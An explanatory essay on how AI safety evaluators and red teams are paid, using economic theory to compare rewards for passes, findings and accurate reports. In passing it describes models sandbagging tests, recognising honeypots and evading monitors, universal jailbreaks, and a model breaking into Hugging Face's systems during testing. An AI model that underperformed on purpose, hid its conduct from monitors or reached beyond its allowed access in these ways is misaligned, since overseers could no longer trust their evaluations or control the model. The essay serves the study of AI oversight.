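# Should AI safety teams be rewarded for passing evaluations or for finding failures?

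## Who tests AI models for danger, and what they can be rewarded for

AI companies test their models for danger, using their own staff or outside testers they hire. Some tests look for abilities that could seriously help someone cause great harm, such as by carrying out a biological attack or breaking into critical computer systems. Others look for weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse, or for bad conduct by the model itself. A planned test of any of these kinds is called an evaluation. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the results to decide whether to release a model, what protections it needs and, increasingly, how to train it further.

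People who test AI models for a living can be influenced by what earns them money, promotion and praise, both in how hard they look for problems and in how plainly they report them. An evaluator whose bonus depends on an on-time launch has a reason to stop looking early, while a fee for every failure encourages evaluators to keep looking but also to pad their reports with weak findings. Which reward works best depends a good deal on who is testing and what their results can prove.

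### The people and what they produce

A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing a model. People who build safeguards train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they write filters that block harmful answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists such filters, with exemptions for trusted users, among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

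Internal evaluators produce measurements and a written judgement. They choose the tasks, run the model on them and handle elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do, so that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than a weak test. At Anthropic, in-house experts also draft the Risk Report, a public account of the dangers the company sees in its models. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months.

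A red team tries to make a model or its safeguards fail before an attacker does. Its members may be staff, hired specialists or other AI systems, and they deliver working attacks. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) describes a Red Teaming Network of outside experts who look for cybersecurity, biological, chemical and societal risks.

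Safety reviewers judge whether the results justify releasing or using the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out its scaling policy, make the final decision. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

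Outside testers include specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and anyone who responds to a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each verified flaw they report. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), these organisations often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

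These jobs can overlap, since in a small team the same engineer may build a filter and then attack it. Paying that engineer when the filter holds is a normal way to reward building it, but it also gives them a reason to attack it less forcefully.

### What a pass means

A pass is a result that speaks for releasing the model. (The word has a confusing second use. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal duties, a model "passes" a capability test by scoring high, which is the worrying outcome.)

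A model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation by scoring low. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators think of ways the system could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take some action, such as holding back the release, if it can. The third step is the weak point, because a low score can mean either that the model can't do the tasks or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to get it to do them.

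The gap between a model's test score and its actual ability can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a now-dated example. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory bug. Another project then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works), and the success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A reviewer who had seen only the 5% figure would have cleared a model that could exploit every flaw in the set.

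In a safeguard test, a pass means that the attackers failed, which is informative only if they were at least as good as the people who will try the same thing after release. Anthropic has adopted the goal of making its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This is a more demanding standard than requiring that the red team fail to get in, because it measures the red team as well as the safeguard.

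Passing a behaviour test means that the testers saw no bad conduct. They may build a honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could do harm apparently unobserved, and watch what it does. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can expose a badly behaved model but can never certify a good one, because a capable system may recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) treats clean evaluations as only one of four claims that a developer must be able to make about models subverting their makers. The other three are that training gave no incentive for subversion, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains in *How we measure alignment* (2026) where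 each falls short.

### Why danger is easier to show than safety

Completing a dangerous task proves that a model can do at least that much, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used poor tools, chosen a stand-in task that the real attack does not require, or overlooked the method an attacker would use. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

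A clean test result is stronger evidence of safety when the test catches more real dangers. If reviewers initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at *p*, and the test catches a real danger with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm, then the chance of danger after a clean result is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). If the initial chance is 30%, a clean result lowers it to about 4% when the test catches nine dangers in ten, and to about 18% when it catches half. When the test catches only a tenth, the chance is still about 28%, so the reviewers have learned almost nothing. A positive result would raise the chance to 100% in all three cases.

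The reviewers get the same clean report from all three tests. The tester is best placed to know which test produced it, because the tester decided how many days to spend and when to give up. So a reward that affects the tester's effort also affects how much the report is worth.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the field, describe capability evaluations as setting an upper bound on what a model can do when testers push it to its limits. Barnett and Thiergart hold that no current method can set one. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Grey and Segerie also write that evaluations cannot definitively prove that an ability is absent, and Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse. For misuse, testers need only outdo the likely attackers, and a company can give them advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the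 model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no such exception for a model that might act harmfully on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

### From test results to release decisions

A company's safety framework ties test results to decisions by setting thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger precautions. OpenAI describes two in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. Crossing a threshold therefore makes release slower and more expensive but does not forbid it.

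In 2026, OpenAI assessed whether its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which includes finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out. The company restricted the model's network and tool access, and paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the stricter security rules. On September 1, after more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

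OpenAI treats a one-off attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it can do, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had. A "cannot rule out" standard like this makes weak testing less rewarding, because a test that finds nothing does not automatically clear the model. Weak testing still has some benefit, though, because somebody has to judge whether the testing was thorough enough to rule the danger out, and that person also has career incentives.

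The frameworks leave a lot to such judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally undertook to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of setting fixed safety levels. It also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025), and in August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on paper. According to CSET's summary, developers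 should release a model only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels, but someone still has to judge what is acceptable.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Testing can produce missed failures and false alarms. A missed failure is a real danger or flaw that testing did not report. A false alarm is a reported failure that is not real or does not matter. Examples include a jailbreak that gets past the filters but yields useless instructions, and a high score on a stand-in task that has little to do with real attacks.

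Missed dangers and false alarms both do harm. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. Responding to an alarm can also take substantial resources. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20%, and the company also paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment. Those resources are well used if a warning is sound, but a false warning wastes them and will probably make the company listen less carefully next time.

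People also notice false alarms sooner than missed failures. A false alarm annoys a product manager, who then has good reason to check it. A missed failure may go unnoticed for months, or forever if no attacker finds it. A manager who judges testers by their visible mistakes will therefore mostly punish false alarms, perhaps without intending to.

### Four ways to reward a tester

A hypothetical evaluator earns a salary of $200,000 to test whether new models could help with a biological attack. The employer could write the rest of the contract in at least four ways.

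- A pass-based reward rises when the model passes or the company releases it on time. The contract adds a $40,000 bonus if the model clears its biological evaluations by the planned launch date.
- A finding-based reward rises with the failures a tester shows. The contract adds $5,000 for each failure that a colleague can reproduce, and $50,000 for a universal jailbreak.
- An accuracy-based reward depends on whether the tester's report, good or bad, matches a later independent check. Here someone from outside the team repeats a tenth of the evaluator's tests without warning (a back-check), and the bonus of up to $40,000 depends on how closely the two sets of results agree.
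- Flat pay with protected independence leaves the results out of it. The contract pays $220,000 with no bonus, runs for a fixed three years, allows dismissal only for misconduct or neglect of the work, and has the evaluator report to a committee of the board and not to the head of the product.

Evaluators can be rewarded with promotion, praise and job security as well as money, though money is the easiest to write down. If the promotion committee counts launches, an evaluator on flat pay is still rewarded for passes, and a raise that comes with a new title can easily outweigh a bonus. Praise can have the same effect when the chief executive thanks the team that "got us over the line" and nobody mentions the person who held things up for a fortnight. Job security matters too, because an outside firm that hopes for a second contract has a motive to please its client even if its fee is fixed.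 Anthropic has recognised this problem and says its outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

### Requiring a pass is not the same as rewarding one

A company can require a model to pass its evaluations before release without paying the tester more when it passes. Similarly, people must pass a driving test before they can drive alone, but the examiner earns the same whether they pass or fail. An argument against rewarding testers for passes is therefore not an argument against release requirements. If anything, a strict requirement makes the tester's pay matter more, because the release depends on the tester's report.

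The separation can break down unintentionally. If a company requires a model to pass an evaluation before launch and gives every employee a bonus when it launches, the evaluators earn more when the model passes. Owning company shares can have a similar effect.

Outsiders can learn what an AI company requires of its models much more easily than what it rewards its safety staff for. European regulators evidently think these rewards matter. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, the EU code's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives and staff independence that encourage unbiased assessments of risk. Anthropic's policy has a governance section with eight measures, several of which would help an evaluator who has bad news to report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation,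 and it will not use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. None of the eight measures concerns bonuses, performance reviews or promotion, so the section doesn't show whether finding a failure would help an evaluator's chances of promotion more than a launch would.

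## What economic theory says about paying people for bad news

Little has been published about how AI companies reward their safety staff, so predicting the effects has to start partly from theory. In economics, principal-agent theory is about how one party, the principal, should pay another, the agent, whose effort the principal can't observe. A small branch of it deals with agents who learn things the principal would rather not hear.

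### Fifty for a pass or fifty for a failure

Suppose a model has a serious failure with probability 0.3. If the failure exists, careful testing finds it 80% of the time and cursory testing 20% of the time. The extra hours and tedium of careful testing cost the tester the equivalent of $5,000. The company sees the report but not the effort behind it.

Suppose first that the company pays 50 for a pass. A careful tester finds a failure with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and collects the bonus the other 76% of the time, so the bonus is worth 38 on average. A cursory tester finds a failure only 6% of the time, so the bonus is worth 47. The cursory tester therefore earns 9 more on average and also saves the 5 that careful testing costs.

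If the company now pays 50 for finding a failure, the expected bonus is 12 for a careful tester and 3 for a cursory one. The difference of 9 is more than the 5 that careful testing costs, so the tester is better off being careful.

The pass bonus also makes a clean report less reliable. After a clean result, the chance that the failure is present is about 26% if the tester was cursory and about 8% if the tester was careful. These figures assume that testers report failures honestly, even though they give up 50 by doing so. If testers can hide the failures they find, every report will be clean and they will gain nothing by testing carefully.

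Finding bonuses get into trouble when failures are rare. If the failure exists only 5% of the time, care raises the chance of finding one from 1% to 4%, and a bonus of 50 adds only 1.5 to the careful tester's expected pay. In general, care pays if

bonus × chance of a failure × improvement in detection > cost of care.

With a 5% chance of failure the bonus has to exceed 5 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about 167.

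| Contract | Worth to a careful tester | Worth to a cursory tester | Gain from care, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for a pass, failure chance 30% | 38 | 47 | −14 |
| 50 for a finding, failure chance 30% | 12 | 3 | +4 |
| 50 for a finding, failure chance 5% | 2 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| 167 for a finding, failure chance 5% | 6.7 | 1.7 | about 0 |

The larger bonus doesn't cost the company more on average. The smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile is about 28 when the failure chance is 30% and about 167 when it is 5%, but the company pays the larger one less often, so its expected cost is 6.7 in both cases. The tester, however, has to accept a riskier gamble. Someone with rent to pay may not want to work for a 4% chance of a large bonus, and the size of the bonus also tempts people to cheat.

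### Invented failures

Suppose that a tester who finds nothing can invent a failure, and that reviewers accept one in ten invented failures. With a 30% failure chance and a bonus of 50, the tester is still better off being careful, but by a little less than before, because a careless tester can now earn the bonus with an invented failure. A careful tester also gains by inventing a failure whenever the search finds nothing, so about a quarter of the failures that the company accepts are false.

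This problem gets much worse when failures are rare. If the chance of a failure is 5%, the bonus must rise to about 185 to keep the tester careful. The tester then reports a real failure 4% of the time and gets an invented one accepted 9.6% of the time. As a result, seven in ten accepted failures are false, even though reviewers catch nine out of ten fakes.

With a bonus of 167, a fine of about 19 for each rejected report is enough to make inventing failures unprofitable. But the fine also falls on honest testers when reviewers wrongly reject a real finding, and testers who are unsure won't report their doubts. Bonuses for findings therefore suit failures that reviewers can easily confirm, such as a jailbreak they can run again, much better than judgements like "this model would probably help a novice make a pathogen".

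False reports can also make true ones less informative. *Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) models a decision maker who delays a risky choice until news about it arrives, while an agent with other interests may be able to fake that news. Because she can't tell fake news from genuine news, she learns less from the genuine news, and the possibility of faking distorts how she searches for it. A company that can't tell whether its red team's findings are real may reasonably start to discount them.

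### Paying a builder to admit trouble

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997), the best-known formal treatment of rewards for bad news, models someone running a project who can see that it is going wrong. The model has five steps.

1. The company announces what it will pay in each case.
2. The agent works hard or takes it easy. Hard work costs the agent something extra, and the company can't see which the agent chose.
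3. The agent privately learns *x*, the chance that the project will succeed. Hard work makes high values of *x* more likely.
4. The agent reports *x*, truthfully or otherwise.
5. The company continues the project or cancels it. If it continues, everyone eventually sees a success or a failure. If it cancels, nobody ever learns which it would have been.

Neither side minds risk, and pay can't fall below some minimum.

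Take first a company that can't cancel. The cheapest contract that gets hard work out of the agent pays the minimum after a failure. After a success it pays the minimum plus

extra cost of hard work / rise in the expected chance of success.

If an agent needs 5 in extra expected pay to work hard, and hard work raises the average chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3, the premium for success is 5 / (1/6) = 30. The agent's report doesn't affect the pay, so the agent has no reason to lie, and the company gets an early warning without paying extra for it. The company can use the warning in any way that doesn't affect the project's outcome, for instance by licensing a fallback technology that will be valuable if the project fails.

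Cancelling a project is different. Suppose a success earns the company 300 and a failure loses it 300, so a project is worth continuing only if *x* is above 0.5. Suppose also that all values of *x* are equally likely for an idle agent, while for a hard-working agent the likelihood rises in proportion to *x* (a simple case of an example in Levitt and Snyder's footnotes). If the company cancels every project below 0.5, the cheapest workable contract pays a premium of 60 for a success, 30 for a warning that leads to cancellation, and nothing for a failure the agent didn't warn about.

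The payment for a warning has to fall between the payments for success and failure. Suppose success pays 60, a warning pays 30 and failure pays nothing. An agent whose project has a 20% chance of success expects 12 from keeping quiet, so they will give the warning and take the 30. An agent whose project has an 80% chance expects 48 from carrying on, so they will continue. Agents would declare every project doomed if a warning paid as much as success, and would never declare one doomed if it paid no more than failure.

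But an agent who did no work can also collect the 30. Idle agents have more bad projects, so they collect it more often, and the company has to double the success premium from 30 to 60 to keep hard work worthwhile. The company's expected payment above minimum pay rises from 20 to 42.5. When the company cancels a project, it loses its only evidence of how hard the agent worked.

Levitt and Snyder conclude that the company should promise in advance to continue some projects it expects to lose money on. In the example, a company that never cancels expects to keep 80 after paying the premiums, and one that cancels every losing project keeps 82.5. The company does best by cancelling only below about 0.36, which leaves it with 91. Continuing a project just under the break-even point loses little money, and the promise strengthens the agent's incentive on every project.

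Keeping that promise is hard. When an agent reports a 40% chance of success, the company expects to lose 60 by going on and will want to stop. If it can't commit, agents will believe only a cutoff of 0.5. The company may then do better not to ask for warnings at all, as it would in this example if the stakes fell from 300 to 250. Levitt and Snyder suggest practical ways of committing, such as moving a team off site with its own budget, letting the agent decide whether to cancel, or having a boss who is too busy to interfere.

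An AI company shouldn't take this part of the advice literally. In Levitt and Snyder's economic model, the company that decides to continue a project bears the loss if it fails. If a dangerous AI model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on other people, so going ahead with some bad projects to keep the engineers motivated looks indefensible. Levitt and Snyder also had no systematic data to test their predictions and offer only anecdotes in support, such as the lighter sentences courts give for guilty pleas.

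### When someone else does the testing

The biggest obstacle to applying Levitt and Snyder's results to AI testing is that their agent runs the project. A project is more likely to look hopeless if its builder slacked, so bad news from a builder is partly evidence against the builder. Bad news from a separate tester is evidence in the tester's favour. In the opening example, a careful tester reports a failure 24% of the time and a cursory one 6%. These contracts all pay most for the results that effort makes more likely, which puts a builder's honest warning in the middle of the pay scale and a tester's proven failure at the top.

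Splitting the two jobs also makes the builder cheaper to motivate. Levitt and Snyder don't work out this case, but it is easy to add to the example. If a separate tester learns *x* and reports it honestly, the company no longer has to pay the builder to reveal bad news, and it no longer has a reason to continue projects it expects to lose money on. It can cancel every project with *x* below 0.5 and pay the builder a premium of 24 for a success and nothing extra for a cancelled project. The builder then expects a premium of 14 from working hard and 9 from taking it easy, and the difference just covers the 5 that working hard costs. The company keeps 111, compared with 91 under the best contract with a builder alone, so it could spend nearly 20 on the tester and still be better off.

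That calculation assumes the tester sees what the builder sees, but the people who trained a model usually know things about it that outsiders don't. It also assumes the tester can withstand pressure from the builder, who expects about 10 if a project with a 40% chance of success continues and nothing if the tester speaks up. If the same engineer does both jobs, the company has to choose between a contract that suits building and one that suits attacking.

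Levitt and Snyder single out independent auditors and outside consultants as people who can deliver bad news cheaply, because they didn't help create the situation. But they add in footnotes that an auditor who later realises he missed a fraud has his own mistake to hide, and that a manager may hire a consultant to support a view the manager already holds. The first qualification seems especially relevant to AI. An evaluator who cleared last year's model has a stake in not discovering that its safeguards were broken all along, which is a reason to give old models to new testers occasionally.

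Even after the split, if a tester warns that a model could help with a biological attack and the company withholds it, nobody will see whether the warning was right. Levitt and Snyder mention a theoretical fix, which is to let a few randomly chosen condemned projects run anyway and pay enormous sums for the ones that succeed. Companies should not release dangerous models at random to check on their evaluators, but they can use back-checks to judge a tester even when the model is never released.

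### When the finding ends the job

In the models so far, bad news either turns up on its own or is found by a single kind of search. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) lets the agent choose what to look for. The agent divides each working day between searching for proof that a project is good and searching for proof that it is bad, and earns a wage for as long as the search continues. The company can promise a reward for either kind of proof, but it can't promise to keep employing the agent.

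Kuvalekar and Ravi find that the company should pay either nothing for bad news or exactly as much as for good news, because any amount in between is wasted. A contractor whose remaining engagement is worth $100,000, and who would get $30,000 for a discovery that ends it, will put off looking for that discovery for as long as possible. In the model, the agent does look for bad news when the company's confidence is so low that it is about to end the project, but only enough to stop confidence falling further, since each search that finds no flaw raises it slightly. Once the reward matches the value of the job, the agent is willing to search for flaws properly, and paying more has no further effect.

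Whether the company should pay for bad news at all depends on how informative the two searches are and what they cost. If the search for flaws is informative enough and the work is expensive, rewarding bad news is worthwhile whether or not the project looks promising at the outset. In other cases it is worthwhile only if the project does look promising, because a company that expects good news can offer a generous reward for bad news that it will seldom have to pay.

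Earlier theory mostly dealt with how to get agents to reveal bad news they already had. Kuvalekar and Ravi also cite work by Manso, who found that a company may need to tolerate or even reward early failure to get its staff to innovate. Kuvalekar and Ravi's own contribution matters more for evaluators, who rarely find a universal jailbreak by accident and usually have to decide to look for one.

Kuvalekar and Ravi make two assumptions that fit AI testing badly. They treat good news as conclusive, but no test result proves a model safe. They also assume that bad news ends the work, but in AI it often creates more, because the company patches the flaw and asks the same people to attack the patch. A red team paid by the day may therefore gain from finding a flaw, and gain more from finding flaws one at a time. The model applies better to an outside firm that fears losing the client over a damning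 report. Kuvalekar and Ravi also set aside the possibility that the agent fabricates bad news or sabotages the project, so their case for equal rewards holds only where reviewers can catch fabrication and sabotage.

### The part of the job that nobody can count

Besides finding failures, people who test AI models think up new ways a model could cause harm, notice odd behaviour that isn't on any checklist, and explain honestly how little a clean result means. A company can't easily count this work the way it can count jailbreaks.

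Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when an employer rewards the countable part of a job. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. (One teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her classes the answers.)

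In the model, people have a limited amount of attention, and more of it for one task makes every other task more of an effort. The right bonus for the measurable task then depends on what it does to the unmeasurable one. Leaving aside the cost of risk to the worker, the best rate is

*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measurable task, *B*₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasurable one, and *k* is how much of the second the worker gives up for each unit of the first. If an extra hour of routine jailbreaking is worth 10, an extra hour of open-ended investigation is worth 15, and each hour of the first displaces half an hour of the second, the company should pay 2.5 for jailbreaking and not 10. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the formula gives −2, and the company should pay no bonus at all. The opposite can also happen. If practice at one task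 makes the other easier, *k* is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for the measurable task alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that flat pay is the best contract for a job with one part that is essential and impossible to measure, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Any bonus on the measurable part, however small, leads the worker to give it all their attention, so the essential part gets none and the job is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the worker still puts in the hours they don't mind working and is content to divide them as the employer asks.

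This is a good argument against paying a bonus per jailbreak to the person who also judges whether a model is safe. But it assumes that people on flat pay will willingly do a fair amount of work and have no other reason, such as hopes of promotion, to favour one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. In the opening example, an evaluator who would get 50 for a pass needs a bonus of 50 for a finding just to be indifferent between the two results. The employer could achieve the same indifference at no cost by scrapping the pass bonus.

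Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing tasks by how easy they are to measure. If two equally able people share a set of tasks, one should do all the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, and the other should do the rest under weak ones. An AI company could apply this by paying some people per verified jailbreak and giving others a salary to design evaluations and write up the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work. In AI safety work, a person looking for jailbreaks is often the first to notice that something else is wrong with the model, but a bonus for jailbreaks alone gives them no reason to record it.

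Some evidence from outside AI supports the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a study of electronics firms by Anderson and Schmittlein, in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent agents on commission. This fits their prediction that employers choose weaker incentives and closer control where output is hard to measure. But those employers want the sales, while an AI company in a hurry may not want the unmeasured part of an evaluator's job done particularly well. No result in this literature deals with that problem.

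### Paying two people to argue opposite sides

Courts don't ask one lawyer to investigate both guilt and innocence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for this, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends. In the model, a decision maker can move in one of two directions or stay with the status quo. Evidence may exist for each direction, and finding it takes effort. The decision maker can recognise good evidence on seeing it, but can't define it well enough in a contract to pay for it, so pay has to depend on the decision.

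A single investigator on such a contract won't search both sides properly. Suppose the investigator can look for evidence in favor of loosening a model's safeguards and for evidence in favor of tightening them, and each search succeeds half the time. Searching one side moves the decision half the time. Searching both also moves it half the time, because the second search produces a case where there was none a quarter of the time and cancels the first search's case another quarter of the time. An equal reward for moving the decision in either direction therefore pays the investigator nothing extra for the second search. Raising the reward for one direction just encourages them to search that side and ignore the other.

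The company can solve the problem by using two advocates. If each search costs 5, it can promise each advocate 20 if the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches wins when they find evidence and the opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected reward is 5, just enough to cover the search.

Timing complicates this when, as in Beniers and colleagues' model, advocates search over two periods and may find their evidence in either. If one side finds something early, the other can no longer win outright and can only pull the decision back to the middle, so the company must pay for the middle outcome as well. As a result, it pays some advocates who found nothing. Having the advocates take turns costs less, because the company can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first one found. An AI company could let the red team go first and have the builders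 answer it. But taking turns means a slower decision or a shorter search on each side, and a red team that gets the shorter search before a launch will miss things.

Whom a company hires matters as well as how it pays them. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. That makes sense for red teams, since someone who loves breaking things or is seriously worried about AI needs less of a bonus to keep looking for failures. But a company that hires such people should expect them to overrate what they find.

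Advocacy works less well when one side can't produce proof. Beniers and colleagues assume that each side can find hard evidence and that nobody can forge or hide it. In AI testing, the side arguing that a model is dangerous can produce a working attack, but the side arguing for release has no comparable proof. It can still help by exposing false alarms. Evidence is also easy to hide inside a company, where the builders control the training records and the red team may have to ask for access.

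Palumbo, comparing legal systems, finds that an unbiased investigator can be trusted to report truthfully if rigid rules limit what the decision maker may do with the report. Whether the benefit justifies the rigidity depends on how likely a search is to find anything. Fixed thresholds for releasing AI models are rules of this kind. The leading companies have been moving towards case-by-case judgement, which strengthens the argument for using advocates instead. Most of these companies already employ many people who will argue for a launch without special pay, so they would only have to add an advocate who argues against it.

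## How rewards for passing change the way AI models are tested

In theory, a tester who earns more when a model passes will search less carefully for its faults. In practice, a tester makes many technical choices, most of which have more than one defensible answer. A reward for passing encourages the tester to choose whichever answer makes a pass more likely, which they can do without lying.

Suppose an evaluator earns an extra $40,000 if a new model passes its biological evaluations by the planned launch date. Even if they would never fake or hide a score, they still have to choose which dangers to test, how hard to push the model, which version to use, what score would count as dangerous, when to stop, and how to interpret an ambiguous result.

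### Which dangers to test

No test plan covers everything, and the gap widens as AI systems get more tools. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that each tool adds at least one thing to check, and that some pairs of tools add another because one tool's output can cause errors when the other uses it as input. If one pair in five adds a check, a system with ten tools has 19 things to check and a system with twenty has 58, so doubling the testing budget would not be enough to keep up.

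So the evaluator has to leave something out, perhaps a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. The trial is expensive and takes months, which are good reasons to drop it, but it may also be the test the model is most likely to fail. An evaluator with no bonus at stake might drop it too, but would lose nothing by arguing to keep it.

Companies make the same kind of choice about whole categories of danger. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. That may have been reasonable, since persuasive ability isn't dangerous in itself. Fortune cites research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Google chose differently, and its *Gemini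 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about fifteen pages on harmful manipulation. A model can't fail a test that its developer has dropped, so a clean record at one company may cover fewer risks than a clean record at another.

### How hard to push the model

Elicitation gives the evaluator the most freedom, because outsiders can see so little of it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples of poor elicitation from the companies' own publications. In one, Anthropic used part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, beating Anthropic's score for it by ten times as much as the newer model did. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman complains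 that it didn't explain why.

The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, reasoning that such a model could probably be improved easily. When Stein-Perlman was writing, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models one attempt on AI research tasks. That is a sensible way to measure reliability, but it can understate danger because people using a model can often try again.

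Stein-Perlman also cites the jump from 5% to 100% on the buffer-overflow tests, which Meta had run first. Meta correctly concluded that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but its tests gave no support for that conclusion. A company that reaches a correct conclusion this way may well trust the same tests next time.

A pass bonus probably has its largest effect on debugging. If a model scores zero because a tool crashed or because it put the right answer in the wrong format, an evaluator hoping for a high score will look for the bug. An evaluator hoping for a low score has no particular reason to doubt the result, so they would fix a bug they noticed but wouldn't search for one.

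Companies have become more open about whether their tests bring out a model's full abilities. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities. Google now includes separate passages on elicitation for cybersecurity and manipulation, and another on whether the model recognised its biological and chemical tests and underperformed on purpose. Admitting doubt helps a reviewer who would otherwise have found the low score reassuring, though it doesn't make the test stronger.

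### Which version to test

A company can test a model before it adds safeguards, to learn what an attacker could do with a stolen or jailbroken model, or afterwards, to learn whether the safeguards work. An evaluator who runs only the second test can get a low score just because the model refuses to answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that companies should report both results.

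Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported results either for versions of a model that seldom refused or for the model with its safeguards on, but not both. Anthropic had tested low-refusal versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but didn't define "low-refusal" and gave no results for the finished safeguards. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards on. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1, saying it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious actors could do. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. OpenAI did best, reporting both kinds of result for o1. It had promised a later report on o3, which already powered its Deep Research product.

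To show why both tests matter, Bowen and colleagues ran a small study. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
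|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Judged by the second test alone, o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 knew far more chemistry, so its safety depended on its refusals and on nobody stealing it. Bowen and colleagues set cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, purely for illustration, and GPT-4o was the only model above both.

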